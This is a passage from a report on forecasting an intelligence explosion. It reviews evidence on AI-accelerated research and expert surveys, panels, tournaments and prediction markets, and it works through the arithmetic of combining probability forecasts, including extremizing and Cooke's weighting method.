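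Discoveries of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 between January and 5 August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of those 39. Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but the evidence is weaker. Submissions of combinatorics papers to a preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, though the number of submissions doesn't measure their quality. People working with AI also solved three problems from well-known lists.

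The third field, algorithm improvement, is the closest to the loop, and it showed no clear acceleration. METR looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. In one, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had made five of the recorded improvements but contributed only a fairly small part of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate.

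Cunningham and Rush were puzzled by this because individual AI-driven improvements had been impressive. They suggest that people may spend more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, that AI may be better at some kinds of problem, that some fields have better records, or that AI companies keep their algorithmic discoveries secret. Secrecy seems plausible because a more efficient training method is worth a lot to the company that finds it, and because secrecy would reconcile the public records with METR's later findings at Anthropic. But it makes the claim that AI is accelerating algorithmic research harder to test. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

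The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI show much shorter task lengths than benchmarks do. At an 80% success rate, he says, the task length in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict.

Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, because their designers choose tasks with clear answers. METR gives the same warning about its own tasks. But four months is a short time for measuring a trend, and if staff give AI harder work as it improves, measured success may stay flat. His argument also uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Slow growth in the length of real-work tasks at OpenAI is therefore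 compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic.

### What would change a five-year forecast?

An observation should move a forecast a lot only if it is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2031. The table shows how three observations in the next twelve months would change that forecast. The chances in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

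| Observation within twelve months | Chance if an explosion is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if observed | Forecast if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches people on a day-long research benchmark | 98% | 88% | 22% | 4% |
| AI progress at a leading company reaches three times its 2024–25 pace | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| AI does month-long, open-ended research projects as well as people | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

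The first row shows why RE-Bench, with its day-long tasks, hardly changed the forecasts in METR's pilot. Participants who already expected AI to master it would learn little from success. They would have learned more from failure, but they thought it unlikely.

Further growth in the share of code that AI writes should hardly move a forecast, since that share was already above 80% in May 2026. AI completing tasks that take people a month, on METR's checkable problems, would be modest evidence, because the faster trends already predict it by the middle of 2027.

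It would be much stronger evidence if an AI system chose and carried out a significant advance in a core stage of training alone, since METR found in autumn 2026 that AI couldn't yet do this. A further rise in the pace of progress at Anthropic, or a similar speed-up at another company, would also be much stronger evidence if independent evaluators could separate it from the effect of growth in chips. Measurements of the productivity gain from one model to the next would also help, because they bear directly on the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial that measures this gain.

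Forecasters should be as ready to lower their estimates as to raise them. The forecast for 2031 should fall if, by the end of 2027, Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old one, AI systems still can't design a useful evaluation, and no pause explains the lack of change. The twofold speed-up would then look like a one-time gain.

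## How are these forecasts obtained, and what do different groups say?

To get a forecast, someone has to turn measurements of AI progress into a probability, and the result depends on who does this and how a researcher asks the question. Researchers have used questionnaires, interviews, a standing panel, a tournament, betting markets and models with estimated inputs, and each method distorts the answers differently.

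### Questionnaires sent to thousands

AI Impacts sends its survey to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It doesn't select them for their views on an intelligence explosion, and enough of them reply to show how widely opinion varies. But about nine in ten of those contacted didn't answer the latest round.

In 2023, 29% of 299 respondents thought the argument for an explosion likely or quite likely to be correct. Chance alone could move that figure by about 5 points either way, but differences in who responds could move it further. If researchers who believe the argument were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share among everyone invited would be about 17%. If the doubters were twice as likely to respond, it would be about 45%. A low response rate doesn't bias the result when both groups respond equally often, but with so many answers missing, nobody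 can check that they do. Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that interest in the topic is linked to people's answers, since attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave much higher probabilities than the most-cited AI authors.

Respondents also spend little time on each question and gain nothing by being right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that AI researchers have no track record in predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how well calibrated they are. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and people checked it.

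### Forty minutes with each researcher

Interviewers can ask forecasters to explain their answers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team found seven of the participants through papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

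Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI systems first help with coding and then gradually come to work on their own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Of the 25 experts, 20 called the risk severe, but that doesn't mean all 20 expected an intelligence explosion. Sixteen of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people (20 + 16 − 25) must have both called the risk severe and doubted that growth would be explosive. These views are consistent, because a small chance of something terrible is a severe risk. The interviewers didn't ask for probabilities, so we don't know how small a chance these people had in mind.

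The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the field.

The recruitment method favoured people who had already thought about the subject, and the order of the questions may have influenced their answers. The interviewers asked about the scenario *AI 2027*, and whether AI research might feed back on itself, before asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion. The definition of an intelligence explosion also varied, with the interview guide referring to growth "beyond our comprehension" and the paper's main table to "exponential growth", which is easier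 to accept.

The counts are also somewhat uncertain. One author identified the themes alone, and a language model sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts. Field and colleagues say in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use, but in the body of the paper they say that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this, and six more gave a mixed one. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

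### The same people every month

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, began in June 2025 and asks its members for probabilities and written reasons each month. At launch, the panel's experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it reweights the public's answers to match the US population. Only 20 of the industry members, about 6% of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

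Because the institute can return to the same people, it can build one survey on another. For example, one of its researchers explained in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* that the panel had listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and the most common answers became the options in a later forecasting question.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts. If we measure variation by variance, the spread for the whole panel is about 40% wider (a factor of √2) than the spread a typical expert reports. A single expert's range, however carefully described, will therefore be too narrow to represent the field.

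Repeating a question shows whether people change their minds. In the first wave, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a "technology of the century". It reports these average answers among people who took part both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
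|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half. The same people answered throughout, so a change in who answered can't explain this, though it might explain changes in the AI Impacts surveys. But people who stay on a panel for nine months may be unusual, and answering questions about AI every month may have led them to take it more seriously.

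The panel's weak point for this subject is its choice of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute designed Wave 4, in November and December 2025, to capture the possibility that AI systems will drive an explosion in their own capabilities. But the highlights it published cover a coding benchmark, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations and the size of data centres. The institute reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of the coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, or five problems out of 15, according to a note under the report. All these questions are easy to resolve, but the answers wouldn't show how much AI research had accelerated.

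The rapid-progress scenario comes closer to an intelligence explosion, but the panel's first question about it was affected by the confusion between a share of votes and a probability. Later waves mostly used the scenario as a condition for other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in Wave 9 the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. The summary of that wave has no question about self-improvement. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which was about possible benefits, including health and wealth.

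One Wave 9 question bears on whether an explosion will happen, rather than whether it could. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would show that governments are willing to step in, but not that they would stop the research.

Most people see only the institute's summaries, which can be misleading. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary of Wave 5, on when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting, left out nuance that changes what the results mean. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

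### Arguing before answering

Forecasters can correct one another's mistakes if they talk, but in open discussion the most senior or most confident person may sway the whole group. Structured protocols are meant to allow the corrections while preventing that influence.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, people answer separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and participants revise their answers. This continues for a few rounds, or until the answers stop changing. In the investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate (IDEA) protocol, each person studies the question and gives a private first estimate. The group then talks directly about why the estimates differ, but doesn't have to agree. Each person gives a private second estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates.

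On questions with known answers, Delphi groups have usually been somewhat more accurate than the average answer of people who never saw one another's reasoning. Nobody can yet run this test on forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because no question about one has resolved.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tried to get people to argue about these topics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 169 forecasters took part, about half of them superforecasters. They refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams, in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

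Participants estimated when an AI system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Participants also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 20.5% and the experts' was 45.5%. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

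Discussion didn't narrow disagreement in every group. For the date of the advanced system, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. There were only nine AI specialists, so one or two of them could account for the increase. Sarma and colleagues note that superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate. Where estimates did converge, that doesn't show that they became more accurate.

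### Predicting the other group's answer

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts for that year, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median answer.

The idea is that if both groups are trying hard to find the truth, and each knows that the other is, your best guess of the other group's median is your own best estimate of the truth. This works less well if you think the other group is biased, because the rule then rewards you for predicting the bias. Two groups could also score well by both giving the same well-known published number, even if it is wrong.

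A bigger difficulty for this topic is private information. Suppose an employee of an AI company believes the chance of an explosion by some date is 40%, because she has seen an unreleased model. She expects the other group, who haven't seen it, to have a median of 10%. Her best answer under reciprocal scoring is then 10%, so the forecast doesn't reflect what she knows. The tournament reduced this problem by also rewarding persuasive reasons, which gives people a motive to share evidence. But she can't share what her employer keeps secret, and for an intelligence explosion the secret evidence may be the most important.

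One question from the tournament gives a rough comparison, although the tournament wasn't a test of reciprocal scoring. Participants estimated the chance that world output will exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year before 2100. They answered with rewards during the tournament, and a larger group answered the same question without rewards in a survey afterwards.

| Group | With rewards | Without rewards |
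|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI specialists only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' answer hardly changed. The experts' answers fell, but the groups answering with rewards were tiny, and we would need five to 20 times as many of some kinds of expert to conclude much. Hadshar's data therefore don't show whether the rewards made a difference.

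### Betting on it

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money or, on Manifold, play money. They react to news faster than yearly surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting platforms have a good record on short, well-specified questions. The incentive to be accurate is weaker for distant or world-changing events.

Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2035 if an intelligence explosion has happened by then. You think the chance is 30%, and you could earn 5% a year by investing elsewhere. Over nine years $1 grows to about $1.55, so the contract is worth 0.30 ÷ 1.55, or about 19 cents today, and you would buy it only for less than that. Betting against the explosion has a 70% chance of paying $1, which is worth about 45 cents today, so you would do that only if the contract cost more than 55 cents. You have no reason to trade at prices between 19 and 55 cents. The market could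 therefore stay at 50% for years even if everyone in it agreed with you that the chance was 30%.

The event itself also changes what the payout is worth. A trader might think that after an explosion money will matter less, or that nobody will be left to honour the bet. If she values a dollar in that world at half its ordinary worth, she breaks even on a 30% belief at a price of

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%.

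A price of 18% could then come from traders who all believe the probability is 30%. Paying interest on deposits would fix the first problem but not this one.

Sarma and colleagues also worry that people with stakes in AI companies may want to push a price up or down, which takes little money in a thinly traded market. Another concern is that a platform has to replace AGI with specific tests it can check. These are usually easier to meet than most people's idea of AGI, so the platform's dates will tend to be earlier than those in surveys. The same problem affects comparisons with Metaculus, where forecasters compete for accuracy scores instead of trading. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

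### Building the number from parts

A forecaster can also estimate the inputs to a model and calculate the forecast from them. For example, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computing power it would take to train AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford that much. This lets people argue about each input separately. But Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the biological estimates move the model's date by decades, and that nobody has independently replicated the model or systematically tested it for weak points.

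Hadshar's post shows that a forecast calculated from a model can be far from forecasters' direct answers. The Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' estimates of some inputs into Cotra's model, which gave roughly a 35% chance that the computing power needed for transformative AI will be attainable by 2070. When asked directly in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070.

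Some of this ninefold difference comes from definitions. The survey defined transformative AI by the 15% jump in world output, and having enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to use it. The model also kept Cotra's own estimate of how much computing power is needed, which the superforecasters may not share. Hadshar warns against treating the model's output as the superforecasters' view. Still, a reader who sees only the modelled forecast could badly misjudge what the people behind it believe.

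Adding inputs to a model doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, focuses on risks such as cyberattacks, but its arithmetic applies to any model. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Most models assume the inputs are unrelated, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. The forecaster has to either ignore these relations or guess at dozens of them.

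Few experts understand both the subject and AI, so some researchers have asked language models to play the part of experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but also a circularity, because the models are estimating the effects of systems like themselves. That concern is especially relevant to forecasts of AI improving itself.

### What groups say when they answer the same question

Comparing groups is useful only when they answered the same question at about the same time. The table gives medians from LEAP, in which three groups answered the same questions.

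| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' share of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030 (asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Data-centre capacity by the end of 2030, in gigawatts (late 2025) | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (spring 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage (spring 2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

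In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions about AI progress. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less. They were also the more cautious group in the 2022 tournament and in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), where they gave 8% and experts gave 20%. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI. They are therefore no longer always the more cautious group on AI capabilities, though nobody has published a repeat of METR's question about acceleration.

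The public differs more from the experts, and expected less progress than they did on 71% of LEAP's early forecasts. Its average view of AI's impact barely changed in nine months.

The evidence conflicts on whether company researchers and academics make different forecasts. Field and colleagues found a clear divide between them. LEAP's first three waves showed almost no differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20, and the institute concludes that the groups see the future similarly. But LEAP's industry group mixes the 20 people from leading companies with 56 others, so a strong view held only at those companies could easily disappear in the average. LEAP's questions are also mostly about how far AI will spread, while Field's are about whether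 AI will take over AI research. Someone could be sure that it will and still expect few driverless cars by 2030.

AI-safety leaders give the earliest dates of any group here. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, and asked respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption.

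The closest match to the safety leaders' question is in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which also asked about feasibility. Its latest medians were 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The safety leaders' forecast is nine years earlier than the first date and 65 years earlier than the second. Their question is about occupations, like the one with the 2098 median, but it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, and those jobs may be the reason the 2098 date is so late. The leaders expect AGI earlier than the researchers do, but we can't tell from these data how much earlier.

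Statements by company heads are an even worse match. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel's medians with predictions such as Dario Amodei's January 2025 prediction that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive by 2026 or 2027. Amodei gave no probability and didn't answer the panel's questions.

### Why do the groups differ?

Company researchers may know more than outsiders. They use new models months earlier, and a former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had seen one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. Anthropic's confidential data surprised even METR's staff. METR's pilot partly fits this explanation. Its two groups nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, and inside knowledge could help settle whether AI will soon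 be able to do them.

But insiders also use public information. One researcher at a leading company told the interviewers about planning around METR's published trend in task length. Shared information wouldn't remove every disagreement, since the pilot's groups still disagreed about extreme events when they assumed the same acceleration.

Self-selection is just as plausible. Company interviewees said "deep believers" often leave academia to join the leading companies, so belief may come before the job. The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path is. Doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may become less certain once they stop seeing the newest models, but four people are too few to tell. A better test would be to follow the same people before and after they change employers. Selection is probably strongest at the summit, since few people would attend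 a meeting on existential risk unless they already thought the risk was serious.

Incentives could bias forecasts in either direction. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. One PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that they could lose funding. Field and colleagues kept their participants anonymous, so neither group had much to gain by distorting its answers, but the divide still appeared. If incentives matter, they probably affect what people come to believe over years of work more than what they tell an interviewer.

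The best-supported explanation is that people read the questions differently, because we can compare the same group's answers to two similar questions. Hadshar reports that 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it will arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't account for differences this large.

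The definition of AGI affects the forecasts more than the choice of group does. The superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13% when AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy just as deeply. When asked whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, they gave medians of about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and linear interpolation gives roughly 43% by 2070. That is 30 points higher, although not all of the superforecasters answered both questions. Superforecasters and experts differed by 12 points on the first definition.

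## How should differing forecasts be combined, and whose should count for more?

Suppose five forecasters give 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80% for an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030, and all five mean the same event. The common rules for combining their answers into a single number give results from 6% to 25%.

### Four rules and one set of answers

The mean adds the probabilities and divides by five, which gives 25.2%. The median is the middle answer, 10%.

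The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 80% becomes odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20), and the other four become about 0.010, 0.053, 0.111 and 0.429. The product of the five odds is about 0.0001, and its fifth root is 0.159. This converts back to a probability of 13.7% (0.159 ÷ 1.159). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some writers call this rule the average of log odds.

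Extremizing pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power above 1. An exponent of 1.5, for example, lowers a forecast of 13.7% (odds of 0.159) to 6.0% (odds of 0.063).

The rules also react differently when one forecaster gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | If the 1% becomes 0.001% | If the 80% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.2% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
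| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.7% | 3.8% | 23.2% |
| The same, extremized with exponent 1.5 | 6.0% | 0.8% | 14.2% |

The forecaster who answered 80% supplies 16 of the mean's 25.2 points, and without her the mean would be 11.5%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. If one person writes 0.001% instead of 1%, the result falls by almost three quarters. That is sensible if the person has strong evidence against the event, but someone who types 0.001% in a survey may only mean "almost certainly not", and then the extra zeros should count for less.

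### What do the forecasters know in common?

How to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree and how much of their evidence they share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts have each seen one flip land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will too. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should rise to 3/4, because together they have seen two heads. Averaging their forecasts would still give 2/3, which is the argument for extremizing.

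The averages are too low in the second case because they count the experts' starting point twice. Both experts began at 50%, and each forecast is still partly based on that figure. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive formulas that correct for this. For the coin, the correct combination is 1.5 times the average forecast minus half the starting probability, or 1.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 1/2 = 3/4. When the experts share some of their evidence, the correction is smaller, and sometimes the best combined forecast is closer to the starting point than the average is.

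Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, reach a similar conclusion by imagining an "oracle" who knows everything that any of the experts knows. The more the experts know in total, and the less their knowledge overlaps, the more extremizing is typically needed to match the oracle's forecast.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a reason that doesn't depend on the forecasters' evidence. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors mostly push very low forecasts up and very high ones down. This moves the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and the average of log odds arguably doesn't either.

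The mean is the right rule when one of the forecasters is correct and we don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and points out a flaw in the geometric mean of odds. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen: an explosion by 2035, a later one, or none. Three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. We could scale the results up so that they total 100%, but then the chance of an explosion by 2035 would depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two outcomes separately.

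A commenter on that post objects that the mean can be absurd. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1%, which makes the tickets look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case that has the same numbers. Nine people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence at 1 in 100 million, based on the sequence's length. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The tenth person is wrong about the lottery but right about the virus, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which case we are in.

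A forecaster who gives 80% for an intelligence explosion may have misunderstood the question, or she may work at an AI company and have used a model that nobody outside has seen. Knowing her reasons matters more here than choosing between a mean and a median. This is a good reason for surveys to collect written explanations, as LEAP does.

Most forecasters of an intelligence explosion rely on the same public evidence, such as METR's task lengths, the companies' own reports and a handful of growth models. They disagree mainly about which model of the future is right, for example whether chip shortages would stop the feedback loop. This resembles the case where the mean is correct, so there is little reason to extremize. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues consider this a stronger signal because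 the methods are independent. The methods do differ, but the people behind them read much of the same news, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Which rule has the best record?

*Average probabilities* and its critics mostly argue from examples, but we can also test the rules on questions with known answers. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares the rules on 899 yes-or-no Metaculus questions. The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better). Always answering 36%, the share of these questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.230.

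| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The mean did worst and the extremized rules did best. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean by 0.016, twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds. This is probably the most useful result in the table for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because the evidence changes within months. Answers from the summer of 2025, such as those in METR's pilot, should count for less than answers from the autumn of 2026.

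The extremized rules' scores are slightly too favorable. The fourth row uses the exponents (about 1.5) that worked best on these same questions. The fifth row uses the 36%, which nobody knew until the questions had resolved, but its exponent comes from theory. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proved that, for a large group, a factor of about 1.73 gives the best worst-case guarantee, provided that each extra forecaster adds less new information than the last. Neyman thinks, however, that people should choose the factor from data. He also suspects that it should be smaller when the forecasts are close together, since that suggests shared evidence.

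### Rare events and the missing base rate

The methods in the last two rows of the table push the forecast away from different points, 50% and 36%. The choice of point matters only a little for ordinary Metaculus questions, but it can reverse the result for a rare event.

When two experts with independent evidence both give 25%, the correct combined forecast depends on the probability they started from. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence that divides the odds by three. Together, the two pieces of evidence divide the odds by nine, so the combined forecast should be 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence that triples the odds. Together, the two pieces multiply the odds by nine, so the combined forecast should be 50%.

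*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the same point with a weather example. If it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means rain is more likely than usual, so extremizing should raise the forecast. The usual practice of pushing every forecast below 50% towards zero would lower it instead.

Let's return to the five forecasters and extremize their 13.7% by the same factor, 1.5, from different starting points.

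| Starting probability | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

Nobody knows which row to use, because there has never been an intelligence explosion and so there is no frequency to look up. Someone who thinks such upheavals are extremely rare might start at 1% and have to treat the five forecasts as strong evidence that one is coming, while someone who starts at 50% because they have no idea would have to treat the same forecasts as strong evidence against it.

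The starting probability of an event is hard to estimate when the event has no precedent, even though it can be easy to estimate for other rare events. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their rules on forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars, and the results suggest that the rules may be more accurate than several leading alternatives. Defaults are uncommon, but lenders have records of a great many loans, so the starting probability is easy to estimate. No such records exist for an intelligence explosion, so the Metaculus results on extremizing don't carry over to this question.

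A commenter on *Principled extremizing* suggests taking the starting probability from an earlier forecast on the same question, or from the answers of people who are well calibrated but know little about the subject. For an intelligence explosion, an earlier forecast is itself a guess, and people who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may not be on this one. Satopää and colleagues use the forecasts themselves to estimate how much the experts' information overlaps, so they can combine forecasts of a one-time event without past cases. But their model still needs a starting probability, which they set at 50%.

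The choice of average often matters less than whether the result is extremized, or pushed away from 50%. The two group medians in METR's pilot were 20% and 8%. Their mean is 14%, and their geometric mean of odds is 12.8%. Extremizing the 12.8% with an exponent of 1.5 would give 5.4%, which is lower than either group's median. People forecasting an intelligence explosion have no good reason to make that adjustment.

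### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Forecasts of dates raise a further problem, because there are two natural ways to average them. For each year, we can average the probabilities that forecasters give for the event happening by then. Or we can choose a probability, such as 50%, and average the dates by which forecasters give the event that chance of happening.

Suppose Ana is certain an explosion will happen between the start of 2027 and the start of 2033, and thinks every date in between is equally likely. Ben thinks the same about the period from the start of 2030 to the start of 2090.

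| | Ana | Ben | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2036 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2060 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 90% chance by | 2032 | 2084 | 2078 | 2058 |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 67% | 2% | 34% | 8% |

The two medians are 13 years apart, and the chance by the end of 2030 is more than four times as high under one method as under the other. Averaging probabilities gives a wider spread because it keeps open the possibility that either Ana or Ben is right. Averaging dates gives a compromise in the 2040s, which Ana would find very strange because she is sure the explosion will have happened by then.

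Ana and Ben's disagreement looks like a dispute between theories, in which one of them is roughly right, so averaging their probabilities suits it better than averaging their dates. Averaging dates would make sense if they were measuring the same thing with random errors that might cancel out, like two people timing a race. Averaging probabilities also works for forecasters who think the event may never happen, since they still have a probability for every year.

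AI Impacts averages probabilities. Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then average the curves in each year. The published date for HLMI is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The fitting step also affects the result. The two forms of the HLMI question gave median raw answers of 20 and 40 years for a 50% chance, but the combined curves reached 50% after 17 and 34 years. A gamma distribution also approaches 100% eventually, so the method can't represent a respondent's view that HLMI may never arrive. This matters little for a date in the 2040s, but it would matter for an intelligence explosion, which many researchers think may not happen at all.

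Grace and colleagues also caution that the band around their 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band because more people replied, not because respondents agreed more. The larger number of replies gives a more precise estimate of the average view.

### Weighting experts by test questions

All these rules treat forecasters as equals. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed the best-known method for giving some of them more weight. Each expert first answers test questions in the same field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

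For each test question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. A well-calibrated expert who answers 20 questions should expect the truth to fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once.

A statistical test then measures how surprising the expert's counts would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. Counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 are very close to what we'd expect, so the calibration score is about 0.97. With counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, the truth fell outside the expert's range eight times out of 20 instead of the expected two, so the score is about 0.006.

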